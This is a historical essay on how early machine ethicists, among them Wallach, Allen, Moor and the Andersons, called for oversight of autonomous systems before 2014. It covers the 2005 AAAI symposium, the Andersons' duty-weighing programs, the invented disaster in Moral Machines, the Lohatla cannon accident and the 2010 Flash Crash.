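# Machine ethicists' calls for oversight and governance of autonomous systems before 2014

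## What machine ethics was and who took part

Machine ethics is the field that tries to make machines behave in ethically acceptable ways, often by having them apply moral principles. A small group of philosophers and computer scientists built the field from about 2000. They expected a rapid spread of autonomous systems, meaning robots and programs that select actions without a person approving each one. Most of their work was on how such systems could make good choices. Some of them, above all Wendell Wallach of Yale University and the philosopher Colin Allen, also called for oversight by people or institutions that would monitor how others build and use these systems and have some way to intervene. Between 2005 and early 2014 they proposed monitoring bodies, limits on military robots and clearer lines of responsibility.

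Fairly ordinary machines prompted the work on machine ethics. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) pointed to the driverless trains already running in Paris and Copenhagen, and to a credit card check. Allen had driven from Texas to California without using his card, and when he tried to buy fuel near the Pacific coast, the pump rejected it. The card company's computer had flagged his account because a purchase almost 2,000 miles from home looked suspicious. A human agent removed the flag after Allen telephoned. Little was at stake in buying fuel, but they asked how people would feel if an automated medical system denied a relative a life-saving operation.

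### Computer ethics and roboethics

Machine ethics deals with how machines themselves behave, while computer ethics, an older field, deals with what people do with computers, such as hacking, copying software and invading privacy. Anderson and Anderson explained the difference in the essay collection *Machine Ethics* (2011) by comparing two vacuum cleaners. A person steers an ordinary vacuum cleaner and is responsible for using it properly. A Roomba moves around the room by itself, and directing its every move would remove the benefit of having it, so any safeguards it needs have to be built in before it starts.

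Ordinary product safety covers part of this, since a robot that short-circuits and starts a fire is no more acceptable than a toaster that does. But Allen and colleagues thought that complex machines needed something further. A system that unknowingly causes harm may be as blameless as the toaster, but someone is still hurt. They argued that to keep harm low, the system has to take possible harmful consequences into account when it selects an action.

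Gianmarco Veruggio, a roboticist at Italy's National Research Council, coined the word "roboethics" for a symposium he chaired in Sanremo in early 2004 (Veruggio and Operto, 2010, *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics*). A European research network then funded a "roadmap" of the subject. According to Veruggio and Operto (2006, *Roboethics*), the roadmap addressed the human ethics of robots' designers, manufacturers and users, not the artificial ethics of the robots themselves. It looked about ten years ahead, and its organisers wanted parliaments, public ethics committees, professional bodies and industry to help write it.

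Writers did not always keep to these definitions. Wallach and Allen (2009), in *Moral machines*, listed "roboethics", along with "machine morality" and "artificial morality", as a name for the effort to build moral machines. Others used "robot ethics" to cover software as well as robots.

### Kinds of ethical machine

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College and editor of the journal *Minds and Machines*, supplied the terms that others in the field argued over most often. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), he sorted agents into four kinds.

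- An *ethical impact agent* is anything whose actions help or harm people, whether or not anyone intended it. A digital watch is one if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
- An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. A cash machine checks the balance, pays out the right amount and often caps the day's withdrawals. It does no reasoning about honesty.
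- An *explicit ethical agent* picks out the ethically relevant facts of a situation, applies general principles to them, and works out a reasonable answer when the principles conflict. Everyday life offered no example. Moor imagined a system that would distribute aid after a disaster such as Hurricane Katrina and decide whom to help first.
- A *full ethical agent* makes such judgements and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality, the capacity to have thoughts about things. A normal adult human being is the standard case.

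When Moor first set out the scheme in 2006, he compared an explicit ethical agent to a chess program. The program represents the position on the board, identifies the legal moves, and scores them by how well they serve the goal of checkmate. An explicit ethical agent would represent a situation, list the possible actions, and score them by some ethical theory. Moor recommended that the field aim for this kind of agent, because he thought full ethical agents might never exist and implicit ones were too modest a goal.

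Anderson and Anderson collected several objections to the scheme. Steve Torrance argued that only organic beings can be sentient, so no machine of the usual sort could become a full ethical agent. Other critics doubted that the line between implicit and explicit agents was sharp. A neural network that learns from examples of good conduct contains no written principle, but nobody has fixed its responses case by case either. Moor (2007) had already allowed, in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, that the difference may sometimes be a matter of degree. Susan Leigh Anderson accepted the line but thought Moor had missed why it mattered. She held that people will trust a machine's conduct only if the machine can justify it by a principle that they understand and find acceptable. Such a principle would also help with oversight, since an inspector can examine it far more easily than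 the inside of a trained network.

Wallach and Allen classified machines differently, on two scales, autonomy and ethical sensitivity. They called the low end of both scales *operational morality*. Allen (2010), in *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, explained that designers and programmers largely decide what behaviour is acceptable for these machines. That works while the machine is in a fairly closed environment with few options, because the designers can foresee the situations and specify a response to each. *Functional morality* begins when designers can no longer foresee the situations, and the machine itself must detect what is ethically relevant and choose among its options accordingly. In Carnegie Council's podcast *Creative Reflections on the History & Role of AI Ethics* (2021), Wallach gave the example of the self-driving car, since nobody can list in advance everything it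 will meet on the road.

Allen did not mean operational and functional morality as strict categories, and he chose the word "functional" to acknowledge that a machine's moral capacities might fall well short of a person's. Operational morality corresponds roughly to Moor's implicit agents. Functional morality is broader than Moor's category of explicit agents because it includes machines that acquire good dispositions by learning. In 2010 Allen judged that machines were becoming more autonomous while relatively few researchers were working on making them ethically sensitive.

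An *artificial moral agent*, or AMA, is a machine that factors moral considerations into its choices. *From Asimov’s laws to real world challenges* credits the term to a 2000 paper by Allen and two colleagues.

### How the field formed

Forerunners included Peter Danielson, who published a book in 1992 on "virtuous robots" for virtual games, and James Gips, who wrote about the prospects for an ethical robot in 1995. Allen came to the subject partly by chance. A leading AI researcher had listed topics on which philosophers could help, including how to make a machine behave ethically, and Allen had just been invited to write for an AI journal. Allen said in the interview that he was no ethicist. He was a philosopher of science and mind who had worked mostly on animal cognition and had taken postgraduate courses in computer science. So he recruited an ethicist colleague, Gary Varner, and they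 asked whether a computer could compute the theories of Kant or Bentham.

The result, written with Jason Zinser, was "Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent" (2000). It gave a reason for pessimism about the direct approach. An action's consequences have no practical limit, so a machine that tried to weigh them all would never finish. The paper also considered testing artificial moral agents with a Moral Turing Test. Alan Turing had proposed judging machine intelligence by whether a questioner could tell a computer from a person in conversation. In the moral version, a judge reads pairs of descriptions of real, morally significant actions, one by a human and one by the machine, with all identifying details removed. The machine fails if the judge picks it out more often than chance would allow. Allen, Varner and Zinser thought this standard might be too low, because people often behave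 badly.

Starting in 2002, a workshop on ethical and emotional decision-making at a conference in Baden-Baden, Germany, brought together many of the later contributors. Iva Smit, a Dutch consultant with a doctorate in organisational and health psychology, chaired it, and Wallach co-chaired it with her in several later years. The first US grant for machine ethics went to Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, his wife Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, and Chris Armen of Trinity College. The National Science Foundation (NSF) gave them $110,631 for 2005 and 2006. They promised two limited-domain prototypes, one of which would learn how to weigh competing duties, as well as a position paper, a website and a symposium, which they held in autumn 2005.

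The NSF abstract *SGER: Towards Machine Ethics* (2005) justified the work by an expected decline in human supervision of machines. A pocket calculator does nothing ethically significant, and a robot on a car assembly line can do serious harm but works under a human operator. Future machines would be able to do harm with much less supervision, so people would have to be able to rely on how the machines themselves behaved.

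In July 2006 the engineering magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems* published a special issue on machine ethics, which the Andersons edited, as the encyclopedia article *Machine ethics* notes. The issue included Moor's typology and the article by Allen, Wallach and Smit, and it brought the subject to working engineers. The field remained small, and in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (2009) Wallach described it as mostly philosophical reflection with a few experiments.

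Wallach had the least academic background of the group. He had been active in the civil rights and anti-war movements, served for a time as a spiritual mentor, and started and run two computer companies before he came to Yale's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics. There he chaired a working group on technology and ethics and worked with others, some at Yale Law School, on the legal problems of new technologies. Bioethicists constantly deal with committees and regulators, which philosophers of mind and computer scientists seldom have reason to think about. This may be part of why he made the most detailed proposals for institutions.

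A separate community worried about machines smarter than humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher without a university post, gave the name *Friendly AI* to the project of giving such a machine goals that stay good for people. The organisation behind this research was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which he co-founded in 2000 and which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its old name refers to the singularity, a predicted point at which machines surpass human intelligence and improve themselves rapidly. A machine that can rewrite its own program might alter its goals in the process, or pursue a badly chosen goal too skilfully for anyone to counter. Its goals would therefore have to be right at the start and survive every later revision. Machine ethicists knew of such worries but planned for the nearer future. Allen,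 for example, wanted to stay with what was likely in the next decade or so.

### Two separate questions

Throughout their work, machine ethicists asked how a machine should make decisions and who should supervise the machine and its makers. They did not always keep the two questions separate.

Machine ethicists proposed several ways for a machine to make ethical decisions. Wallach described *top-down* designs, in which a rule or theory such as utilitarianism governs the machine's choices, and *bottom-up* designs, in which the machine tries out courses of action and learns from reward. Top-down designs make the ethical commitments visible, but the calculations can become enormous and the rules can conflict. Bottom-up designs were limited by the learning methods of the time, which fell short of what a very young child can do. Wallach expected builders would have to combine the two and add something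 like emotional and social skill. Susan Leigh Anderson preferred to give the machine a set of duties, any of which a stronger duty can override. The machine would learn a principle for settling conflicts between duties from cases on which people agree.

Even a perfect answer here would leave the question of supervision open. Moor noted that a robot might be quite competent to choose a woman's next meal, yet she could still rightly insist on choosing for herself. He wrote of what "we" would allow without naming anyone who would do the allowing. Susan Leigh Anderson held that people should not permit machines to act autonomously where correct behaviour is controversial, but somebody would have to set that limit and enforce it. The built-in values are also not neutral, since according to Wallach they are largely those of the engineers or the companies that employ them.

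At times the machine's own ethics looked like a substitute for supervision. The NSF abstract proposed that as machines take on more responsibility, people should hold them accountable in equal measure. It is hard to see what that could mean in practice. Moor answered that we could treat a faulty robot as the cause of the harm and repair it, which is sensible but doesn't settle whether its manufacturer owes anyone anything. Some critics feared that the word "agent" would help people abdicate responsibility for their technology. Allen took the fear seriously, and replied that "artificial moral agent" might jar on users enough to make them wary of overestimating the machine. He gave no evidence for this guess about psychology.

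Allen and colleagues came closest to joining the two questions in 2006. They observed that hundreds of engineers contribute to a complex machine and different companies make its parts, so there may be no single person or group that fully understands how the whole will respond to something new. They concluded that machines need ethical subroutines of their own. The same observation supports a call for oversight at least as well, because responsibility for a machine is easily lost when nobody understands all of it. Allen and colleagues asked who should be responsible when an AMA causes harm, and whether to suspend the project until that was settled, but they left both points open. They proposed more human intervention in machines' decisions as a fallback if AMAs proved too hard to build or manage. Veruggio and Operto put things in the opposite order. They wrote that the premises for putting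 an artificial ethics into robots' control systems would be missing until roboethics had taken deep root in society.

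## The 2005 AAAI symposium and what it left out

From 4 to 6 November 2005, the Andersons and Chris Armen held the symposium they had promised the NSF, at a hotel in Arlington, Virginia. The American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) ran eight symposia there that weekend, including one on machines for elder care. The Andersons considered theirs the first international symposium on machine ethics.

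The organisers wanted people from different disciplines to agree on common goals for the field and on the research needed to reach them. They also hoped research on machine ethics would calm the public, because they believed people feared intelligent machines after imagining them acting on their own without any ethics. This explanation leaves out people who fear what a machine's owner or manufacturer will do with it.

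### Nineteen papers

AAAI (2005) lists a preface and 19 papers from the meeting. Judging by their titles and abstracts, about half of the papers concerned how a machine might work out what it ought to do.

| Subject | Papers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ways for a machine to reach ethical decisions | 10 | *Deontological Machine Ethics*; *The Utilibot Project* |
| What machine ethics is, and the moral standing of machines | 6 | *A Robust View of Machine Ethics*; *The Ambiguous Ethical Status of Autonomous Robots* |
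| The design of sociable robots | 1 | *The Paradox of Social Robotics* |
| Whether robots threaten the human future | 1 | *Ethical Robots: The Future Can Heed Us* |
| Law | 1 | *Additional Thoughts Concerning the Legal Status of a Nonbiological Machine* |

Some papers could go in a different row, but that would hardly change the result for oversight. One paper dealt with law, and none was mainly about institutions or people supervising machines. Judging by their titles, three papers might still have discussed oversight.

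The legal paper was by D. J. Calverley, who returned to the topic in *Imagining a non-biological machine as a legal person* (2008). Calverley argued that law rests on folk psychology, the everyday habit of explaining what people do by their beliefs, desires and intentions. If a machine could form an intention from a belief and a desire and act on it, there would be at least one good reason to count it as a legal person. Calverley also drew on the theory of corporate law, since a corporation is a legal person without being human, and on slavery, under which the law treated humans as property. While a machine is property, an injured person can seek compensation from its owner or maker. If it became a person, the claim might fall on the machine itself, which would need to own something before it could pay. In either case, a court would usually get involved after the harm, so these arguments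 bear on supervision only indirectly.

The "safety valve" in another paper's title is software. Rzepka and Araki (2005), in *What Statistics Could Do for Ethics*, were preparing to build housework robots and saw that a robot would not understand the word "harm" in Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. They proposed using Japanese web pages to work out what is harmful. Their program counts how often people write that they like, love, dislike or hate something, and gives "love" and "hate" 1.3 times the weight of the other two words. Beer scores well and warm beer scores badly. The program also checks how common an action is, on the provisional assumption that the majority is right.

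Rzepka and Araki meant the valve for times when no responsible adult was present. If its main user was at home, the robot would propose an action to that person. If it was alone or with small children, it would have to decide for itself, guided by what most people do. Rzepka and Araki expected the counts to screen out grand schemes too, because the web held about 40.9 times as much on what to do about a cut finger as on what to do when one rules the world. They planned to test the idea in a simulated flat, with intruders. They asked whether a burglar hurt by the robot could sue its owner or programmer, and whether that would still be fair if most of society had in effect chosen the action. They left the question open, and added that in their experiments so far the robot would probably just telephone the emergency services. The Andersons later raised a different doubt, that users might demand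 better than average conduct from a machine.

Selmer Bringsjord's keynote lecture, *Ethical Robots: The Future Can Heed Us*, replied to Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems. Joy had argued in *Wired* in 2000 that people should give up the dangerous parts of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. He had quoted a passage on oversight written by the Unabomber, an anti-technology terrorist. According to the passage, either people will come to depend on machines so heavily that they cannot switch them off, or a tiny elite will keep control of the machines and, through them, of everybody else. Bringsjord called the argument fallacious and doubted that machines would ever match human minds. He pointed out that even the best machines could not converse at the level of a sharp toddler, which was true at the time, though machines can do so now.

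Bringsjord concluded that we should worry less about robots than about what some people may do with them, but he proposed regulating the robots by logic rather than supervising those people. He and two colleagues worked on deontic logic, a formal logic of obligation and permission, and hoped to prove in advance that a robot would take only permitted actions and would carry out every obligatory one. Human overseers would affirm the ethical code that the logic enforced. The method does not specify who the overseers are or what happens when an owner prefers a robot without the code. A proof also depends on the accuracy of its inputs, so it offers little protection if the robot's vision system misclassifies a child as a sack.

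### Adding up pleasure

The organisers' own contribution included a program for act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net good for everyone affected. Their version measured good as pleasure. For each possible action, the program takes the intensity of each person's pleasure or displeasure on a scale from 2 to −2, its duration in days, for example, and the probability that it will occur. It multiplies the three numbers and adds the products:

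total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability), over all the people affected

The program then picks the action with the highest total. Suppose a home robot notices that an elderly woman has skipped a pill. It can tell her daughter or say nothing. The figures here are invented.

| Action | Person and effect | Intensity | Days | Probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the daughter | Mother, annoyed | −1 | 2 | 0.9 | −1.8 |
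| Tell the daughter | Daughter, relieved | +1 | 3 | 0.8 | +2.4 |
| Say nothing | Mother, ill | −2 | 4 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| Say nothing | Daughter, worried | −1 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

Telling the daughter scores +0.6 and saying nothing scores −1.0, so the robot tells her. If the mother's annoyance is one step worse on the scale, −2 instead of −1, telling scores −1.2 and the robot says nothing.

The Andersons thought that a machine might follow this theory better than a person does, because it would do the arithmetic strictly, without favouring friends, and might consider actions that a person would overlook. These advantages mostly apply once the numbers are available, and the Andersons treated gathering the numbers as a separate problem. But somebody has to decide how much an old woman minds being reported on, and a company that sells robots to worried daughters has a reason to choose −1. The formula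 counts her refusal to be watched only as displeasure, which her daughter's relief can outweigh. It also does not provide for anyone to check the estimates afterwards or to withdraw the robot if they were wrong.

The Andersons acknowledged that act utilitarianism can sacrifice one person's rights for the greater good, which was one reason they preferred several duties. They also imagined the program as an adviser that would prompt its user to consider other options, leaving the decision to a person. Using several duties improves the machine's reasoning, but somebody still has to decide how far each action satisfies or violates each duty.

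### Machine ethics as an alternative to giving up

In 2007 the Andersons gave a political reason for their work, suggesting that society's willingness to let researchers develop autonomous intelligent machines might depend on whether they could build in safeguards against unethical behaviour. Joy wanted people to relinquish dangerous technologies, but the Andersons believed machine ethics was a more realistic solution. They accepted that society should weigh the benefits and harms of continuing the research against those of stifling it. But they warned that a society that decided to stop might be unable to prevent some researchers from carrying on, and would then need ethical principles it could insist on building into the machines. They thought society should most fear sharing the world with autonomous intelligent machines that had no ethical component.

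Anderson and Anderson (2010) made the same political point three years later in a magazine article, *Robot Be Good*. They wrote that people might reject autonomous robots altogether if they came to suspect that intelligent robots could behave unethically, and that the future of AI could be at stake.

The claim about public opinion may be right, but the Andersons had little evidence for it. They cited fiction, from the robot uprising in the 1920 play *R.U.R.* to *The Matrix*. These works show that audiences enjoy the theme of rebellious machines, but they aren't evidence of what people will refuse to buy or what a legislature will forbid. The Andersons also wrote of "society" allowing or stifling research without naming a body that would grant permission or a test that a machine would have to pass.

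A deeper problem with the comparison to Joy is that required safeguards, like a ban, need inspectors and penalties. If society cannot stop a determined researcher from building an autonomous machine, it is hard to see how it could make the same researcher install an ethical component. The Andersons could fairly reply that more companies would comply willingly with their demand, since a ban would make a company give up its product, while a required safeguard would let the company sell it at some extra cost. Ready-made principles would also help the many builders who mean well but do not know how to proceed. These are reasonable grounds for preferring safeguards to relinquishment, but safeguards would still need enforcement because builders who mean harm are the least likely to install them.

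It was also unclear who would judge the safeguards. The Andersons hoped that convincing the public that ethical machines were possible would maintain support for AI research, but researchers who want permission to continue their work are poorly placed to certify their own machines. The closest the Andersons came to an outside check was a revised Moral Turing Test. An evaluator would compare the machine with a trained ethicist, rather than an ordinary person, facing the same dilemma, and would see the principles behind both answers. They had not yet run the test as of 2007. When critics asked who would deploy such machines given the possible liability, the Andersons replied that the liability already existed and that machine ethics would reduce it. Their reply did not address how a court should divide the blame.

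### Only where ethicists agree

The Andersons proposed only one firm limit, which was to keep machines out of ethically controversial areas. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (2009), they accepted this limit "even if it means that we cannot use them as some would like". They wrote then that we should "probably" not let machines act without a consensus among ethicists, but by 2010 they had dropped the "probably".

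They seem to have become stricter over time. In 2007 they admitted that ethicists could not yet resolve every dispute, and only hoped that not too much of the machine behaviour in question would fall in disputed areas. In November 2008, in a reply to *Moral Machines* posted on Wallach and Allen's blog, they wrote that they had consistently thought it unwise to let machines act in such areas.

This appears to be the most restrictive proposal from the symposium's circle. Philosophers disagree about a great deal, so it could exclude many machines, and armed robots are an obvious candidate. The Andersons had cited the US Army's plans for robotic vehicles with anti-tank weapons as a reason machine ethics mattered, but they never explained who would tell the army to stop.

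The Andersons thought that finding the boundary would be easy, since it only required looking at where people agree and where they don't. Their own research suggests that it takes more than that. They studied a single medical dilemma, in which a patient refuses a treatment and a health-care worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. The worker has duties to respect the patient's autonomy, to prevent harm and to do good. The Andersons scored each action on each duty from −2 to +2.

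One patient, for example, refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, understands the consequences, and is unlikely to suffer severe complications. Accepting the refusal scores +2 for autonomy and −1 for each of the other duties. Challenging it scores −1 for autonomy and +1 for each of the others. The correct answer is to accept. The scheme allows 18 cases of this kind. From the answers to four of them, the program learned a principle that gave the correct answer in the other 14. Under this principle, the worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would allow any harm or a severe loss of benefit.

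The right answers came from Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock's discussion of similar cases. Anderson and Anderson believed that bioethicists agreed with those answers, which was a sensible start for a prototype. A limit on what companies may sell would need a firmer basis. Someone would have to choose which ethicists count, decide how much dissent rules out a consensus, and review the matter when opinion changes. The Andersons wanted their framework to allow for updates as ethicists settled old disputes, but machines already in people's homes would need the updates too.

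Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, later argued that the rule would exclude little of practical importance. They expected consensus in areas such as assisted driving, eldercare and search and rescue, because people agree more readily on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. One of their examples was a car that could take control from a speeding driver. They held that it should not do so when the driver is rushing a passenger to hospital and has set the navigation system accordingly. Most people would probably agree, but any driver could then speed by entering a hospital as the destination. Agreement among ethicists would not show how often that happens, so someone has to collect reports from the road and change the car's rule.

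The Andersons did give a person a supervisory role in one machine, Nao, a small humanoid robot they programmed to remind a patient to take medicine. An overseer, typically a doctor, enters the time for the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could cause, the greatest benefit expected from taking it, and how long the harm would take to develop and the benefit to be lost. From these figures the robot calculates how far it is satisfying or violating its duties as time passes, and it emails the overseer once the patient stands to suffer harm or lose considerable benefit. This arrangement lets the overseer supervise the patient's treatment, but it provides only weak supervision of the robot, because the robot's own calculation determines when it contacts the overseer.

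*Robot Be Good* also changes the guiding principle. In this version, the robot should challenge a patient's refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would badly neglect the patient's welfare. The article omits the earlier condition that the refusal is not fully autonomous, although it assumes the patient is a competent adult. The Andersons may only have been simplifying for a magazine. In a product, though, the change would determine whether a robot may nag someone who has made up her mind, and an inspector would want to know about it.

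### A rejected paper on regulation

At least one paper sent to the symposium was about regulation. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison called for a public movement to regulate the design of intelligent machines. The symposium rejected the paper. In *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, Hibbard blamed a poor reviewing process, though he acknowledged that the organisers had invited him to present a poster and a short abstract. He wrote that the symposium had also turned down a paper on the practical ethical problems of intelligent machines by a well-known writer on AI ethics, whom he did not name.

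Hibbard wrote with a grievance, and the published programme supports only part of his account. He complained that every paper on implementing machine ethics relied on logic, except for one by Marcello Guarini, who trained a neural network on moral cases. He thought the symposium should at least have considered reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards, because he expected whatever the machine learned from experience to override ethics written as logic. His technical point is serious, but his description of the papers is too sweeping, because Rzepka and Araki counted words on web pages and the organisers' utilitarian program did arithmetic.

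Hibbard's other complaint holds up better, since it fits the list of papers. He found no serious discussion of what intelligent machines would do to society, such as putting nearly everyone out of work, and noted that Bringsjord had taken up Joy's worries only to rebut them. Still, the episode is weak evidence of a rift between machine ethicists and people worried about superintelligence. It is unclear whether the reviewers objected to Hibbard's subject or to how he handled it, and the offer of a poster counts against the idea that the organisers wanted to keep the subject out.

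### The reminder robot

In November 2008, researchers met in Arlington for another AAAI symposium, on AI in eldercare, which included a panel on machine ethics. According to a post on Wallach and Allen's blog, the panel watched a video of a simple mobile robot that did little more than set and give reminders, yet the video contained several faults.

- The robot asked a woman whether she had taken her medication, told her to show it the empty pill box, and then lectured her on how important the medicine was. If she was a competent adult, this showed little respect for her autonomy.
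- A relative watched the exchange over the internet. Nothing in the video suggested that the woman had agreed to this or even knew about it.
- The robot promised to remind her when her favourite show and "the game" were on. It probably had no means of judging when a more important duty should override a promise.
- When the show began she had guests, and she told the robot to go away. It replied "You don't love me anymore" and slunk off, which delighted the guests. The post objected that the line encouraged a vulnerable person to expect a loving relationship that the robot could not provide.

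The panel called for an ethical dimension in such technologies. The post concluded that concern about the behaviour of autonomous systems was overdue, since even one of the simplest had these faults. The video is good evidence for that view, and at least as good evidence for outside review. Only the conflict between promises and other duties clearly requires the robot to reason ethically. A designer presumably wrote the line about love, and a reviewer could have removed it before the robot reached anyone's home. The hidden viewer is a matter between the woman, her relative and whoever set up the camera, and someone could use even a robot with excellent principles to spy on her.

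The people who would live with these machines might also have a say in whether to use them. *In the hands of machines* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006) had already proposed deliberation that would include older people as a test of whether using robots in their care was ethical.

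## Moral Machines: a predicted disaster and the choice to embrace, reject or regulate

Oxford University Press published Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines* on 13 November 2008, with a copyright date of 2009. Most of the book is about how to build artificial moral agents, but it opens with an invented disaster in which nobody supervises the machines when it matters, and its last chapter covers danger, liability and public policy. Wallach and Allen used the disaster to argue that machines need some ethics of their own, but it supports the case for oversight at least as well.

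### The disaster of 23 July 2012

The disaster predicted in *Moral Machines* (2008) starts on a Monday, with oil close to $300 a barrel. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, has noticed odd automated trading in energy over the past few weeks. Banks have assured it that their programs are running normally.

In Wallach and Allen's fictional scenario, the price of oil dips at 10:15 on news of large reserves in the Bahamas. Software at the Orange and Nassau Bank finds a way to profit. It emails a quarter of the bank's customers, advising them to buy oil futures, which are contracts to buy oil later at a price fixed now. Their buying will prop up the price for a while, and the bank can then sell futures to its other customers in the expectation of a fall. Wallach and Allen call the plan completely unethical, but no programmer intended it. It results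 from many rules that are each sound on their own.

The email has a stronger effect than intended, and the price of oil climbs far past $300. By 11:30 the heat is also worse than forecast. The software that controls New Jersey's power grid tries to meet the extra demand cheaply, so it favours coal-fired plants over oil-fired ones. A coal-burning generator explodes while running at peak capacity, and blackouts spread across half the East Coast before anyone can act.

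Security software at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, treats the blackouts as a possible terrorist attack. It switches to its highest security level and flags more passengers as suspicious. Five of them are waiting for the same flight to London, so the program locks down the airport and calls in a Homeland Security team. The passengers are already upset, the team loses control at the gate, and shots are fired.

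The Department of Homeland Security then warns the airlines that an attack may be under way, and many start to land their fleets. In the confusion at Chicago's O'Hare Airport, an executive jet collides with a Boeing 777. The collision kills 157 passengers and crew, and falling debris kills seven more people. Meanwhile, a red alert allows robotic machine guns on the Mexican border to fire without human approval. One of them destroys a Hummer returning from an off-road trip near Nogales, Arizona, and kills three US citizens. By the time the markets reopen days later, hundreds of people are dead and billions of dollars have been lost.

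The programs fail together because each one's output causes the next to err. The bank's software inflates the price of oil, and the grid software responds to that price. The airport software then misclassifies an industrial accident as an attack, and its false alarm triggers the rest of the disaster. No program can determine why its input has changed. Wallach and Allen did not say who should have been watching, but the story suggests some answers.

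| Step | Aim | Missing supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| The bank emails its customers | Make a profit | A bank officer who approves advice before it goes out; an SEC inspector who examines the programs instead of taking the banks' word |
| The grid software favours coal | Meet demand cheaply | An engineer who limits how hard the plants may run and can isolate a failing region |
| The airport locks down | Catch terrorists | An officer who telephones the power company before raising the alert |
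| The airlines land their planes | Protect passengers | An official who checks the alert and can withdraw it |
| The border gun fires | Stop hostile intruders | A soldier who approves each shot |

Wallach and Allen concluded, as they had in 2006, that complex systems would have to make moral decisions themselves. That ability would have helped at the bank, where a rule against deceiving customers would have blocked the email, but it would have helped less elsewhere. The grid software did roughly what a conscientious engineer might have done with the same prices. An airport program designed to protect stranded travellers might still have locked the doors if it classified the blackout as an attack. Preventing these steps required someone who could see more than one system at a time.

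Human supervisors can be too slow. In the US blackout of 2003, which the book also discusses, control systems at power plants began to shut down and left people almost no time to intervene. But Peter Danielson, who had written about "virtuous robots" in 1992, objected in his review of *Moral Machines* that Wallach and Allen had extended the urgency of a power grid to software that isn't under the same time pressure. A company whose programs collect personal data from the web has plenty of time for human oversight, though it may not want to pay for it. The fictional bank also had time, since somebody could have read the email before it went out.

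Danielson also thought the emphasis on autonomy drew attention away from ordinary engineering, which can keep people out of a machine's way or keep a person in control of it. A lift is in effect a robot train, but it never has to choose whom to run over because its shaft keeps people off the track. Surgical robots are acceptable in a field with very strict ethical demands because a surgeon controls them in real time.

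### Whether the prediction came true

Wallach and Allen used the story to illustrate their prediction that, within a few years, a computer system would cause a catastrophe by making a decision independent of human oversight. They expected the political response to be as broad as the one to the attacks of 11 September 2001, even if fewer people died. Some people would want more money to improve the technology, and others would want to ban it. They acknowledged that they might turn out to be "poor prophets of disaster".

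Their introduction does not say how bad an incident has to be to count as a catastrophe. A fair test, based on their wording and their story, would have these conditions:

- Hundreds of people die, or the lasting losses run to billions of dollars.
- The main cause is a choice that software made, and not a broken part or a human mistake.
- Nobody approved the choice or had a realistic chance to stop it.
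- It happens by about 2013 and starts a public argument about autonomous machines in general.

Wallach and Allen cited one real accident as a foretaste of the disaster they predicted. In October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers during an exercise at Lohatla in the Northern Cape. Wallach and Allen described the gun as a semiautonomous robotic cannon and noted that early reports conflicted on whether its software or hardware was at fault.

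The accident is a poor example for the book's purpose. Lekota (2007), the minister of defence, described it to parliament in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*. Eight guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart. In their electric mode, a computer keeps the barrels within boundaries that the crew sets in advance. That day the crews were using the manual mode, in which they aim the gun and clamp the barrel in place. The gun on the far right jammed, and technicians repaired it. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung left and fired 15 to 20 shots along the line of guns in under a second. Besides the nine dead, Lekota counted 15 injured, one more than the book does.

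On 25 January 2008, more than nine months before the book came out, a board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure in the linkage between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun. *Lekota* (Semono, 2008) reported that ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The police agreed on the cause, and *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reported that both investigations had cleared the software. They also ruled out human negligence. Richard Young, who ran a defence technology company, disputed the finding on negligence because the evidence he had seen suggested that nobody had fitted the end-stops that keep such a gun from swinging too far.

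The cannon accident was a failure of oversight. The army might have found the sheared pins in time if somebody had been collecting reports of such faults and passing them to every country that owned the guns. The cannon did not make a fatal decision, and moral reasoning in its software would not have saved anyone.

The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 came closer to the story. A mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index and left the job to an algorithm. The TRADE's *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun* (2010) gives the rule that US regulators found in it. The algorithm aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, and it ignored both price and time:

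contracts to sell this minute = 0.09 × contracts traded in the previous minute

If 20,000 contracts were traded in one minute, the algorithm would try to sell 1,800 in the next. If alarmed traders then doubled the volume to 40,000, it would try to sell 3,600, however far the price had fallen. The rule is sensible in a calm market, where it stops a large seller from selling more than buyers can absorb. In a panic, heavy trading doesn't reliably mean there are many buyers, but the rule still makes the algorithm sell faster.

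The Dow Jones index of leading US shares fell 998.5 points within minutes and recovered about as quickly. Fortune's *Why we still can't prevent flash crashes* (2011) records that shares in the consulting firm Accenture went from $40 to one cent in three seconds. No one approved the sales individually, and a reasonable rule did harm by interacting with other traders' behaviour, much as Wallach and Allen had imagined. But nobody died, the market recovered most of its losses, and people had chosen the algorithm and its settings.

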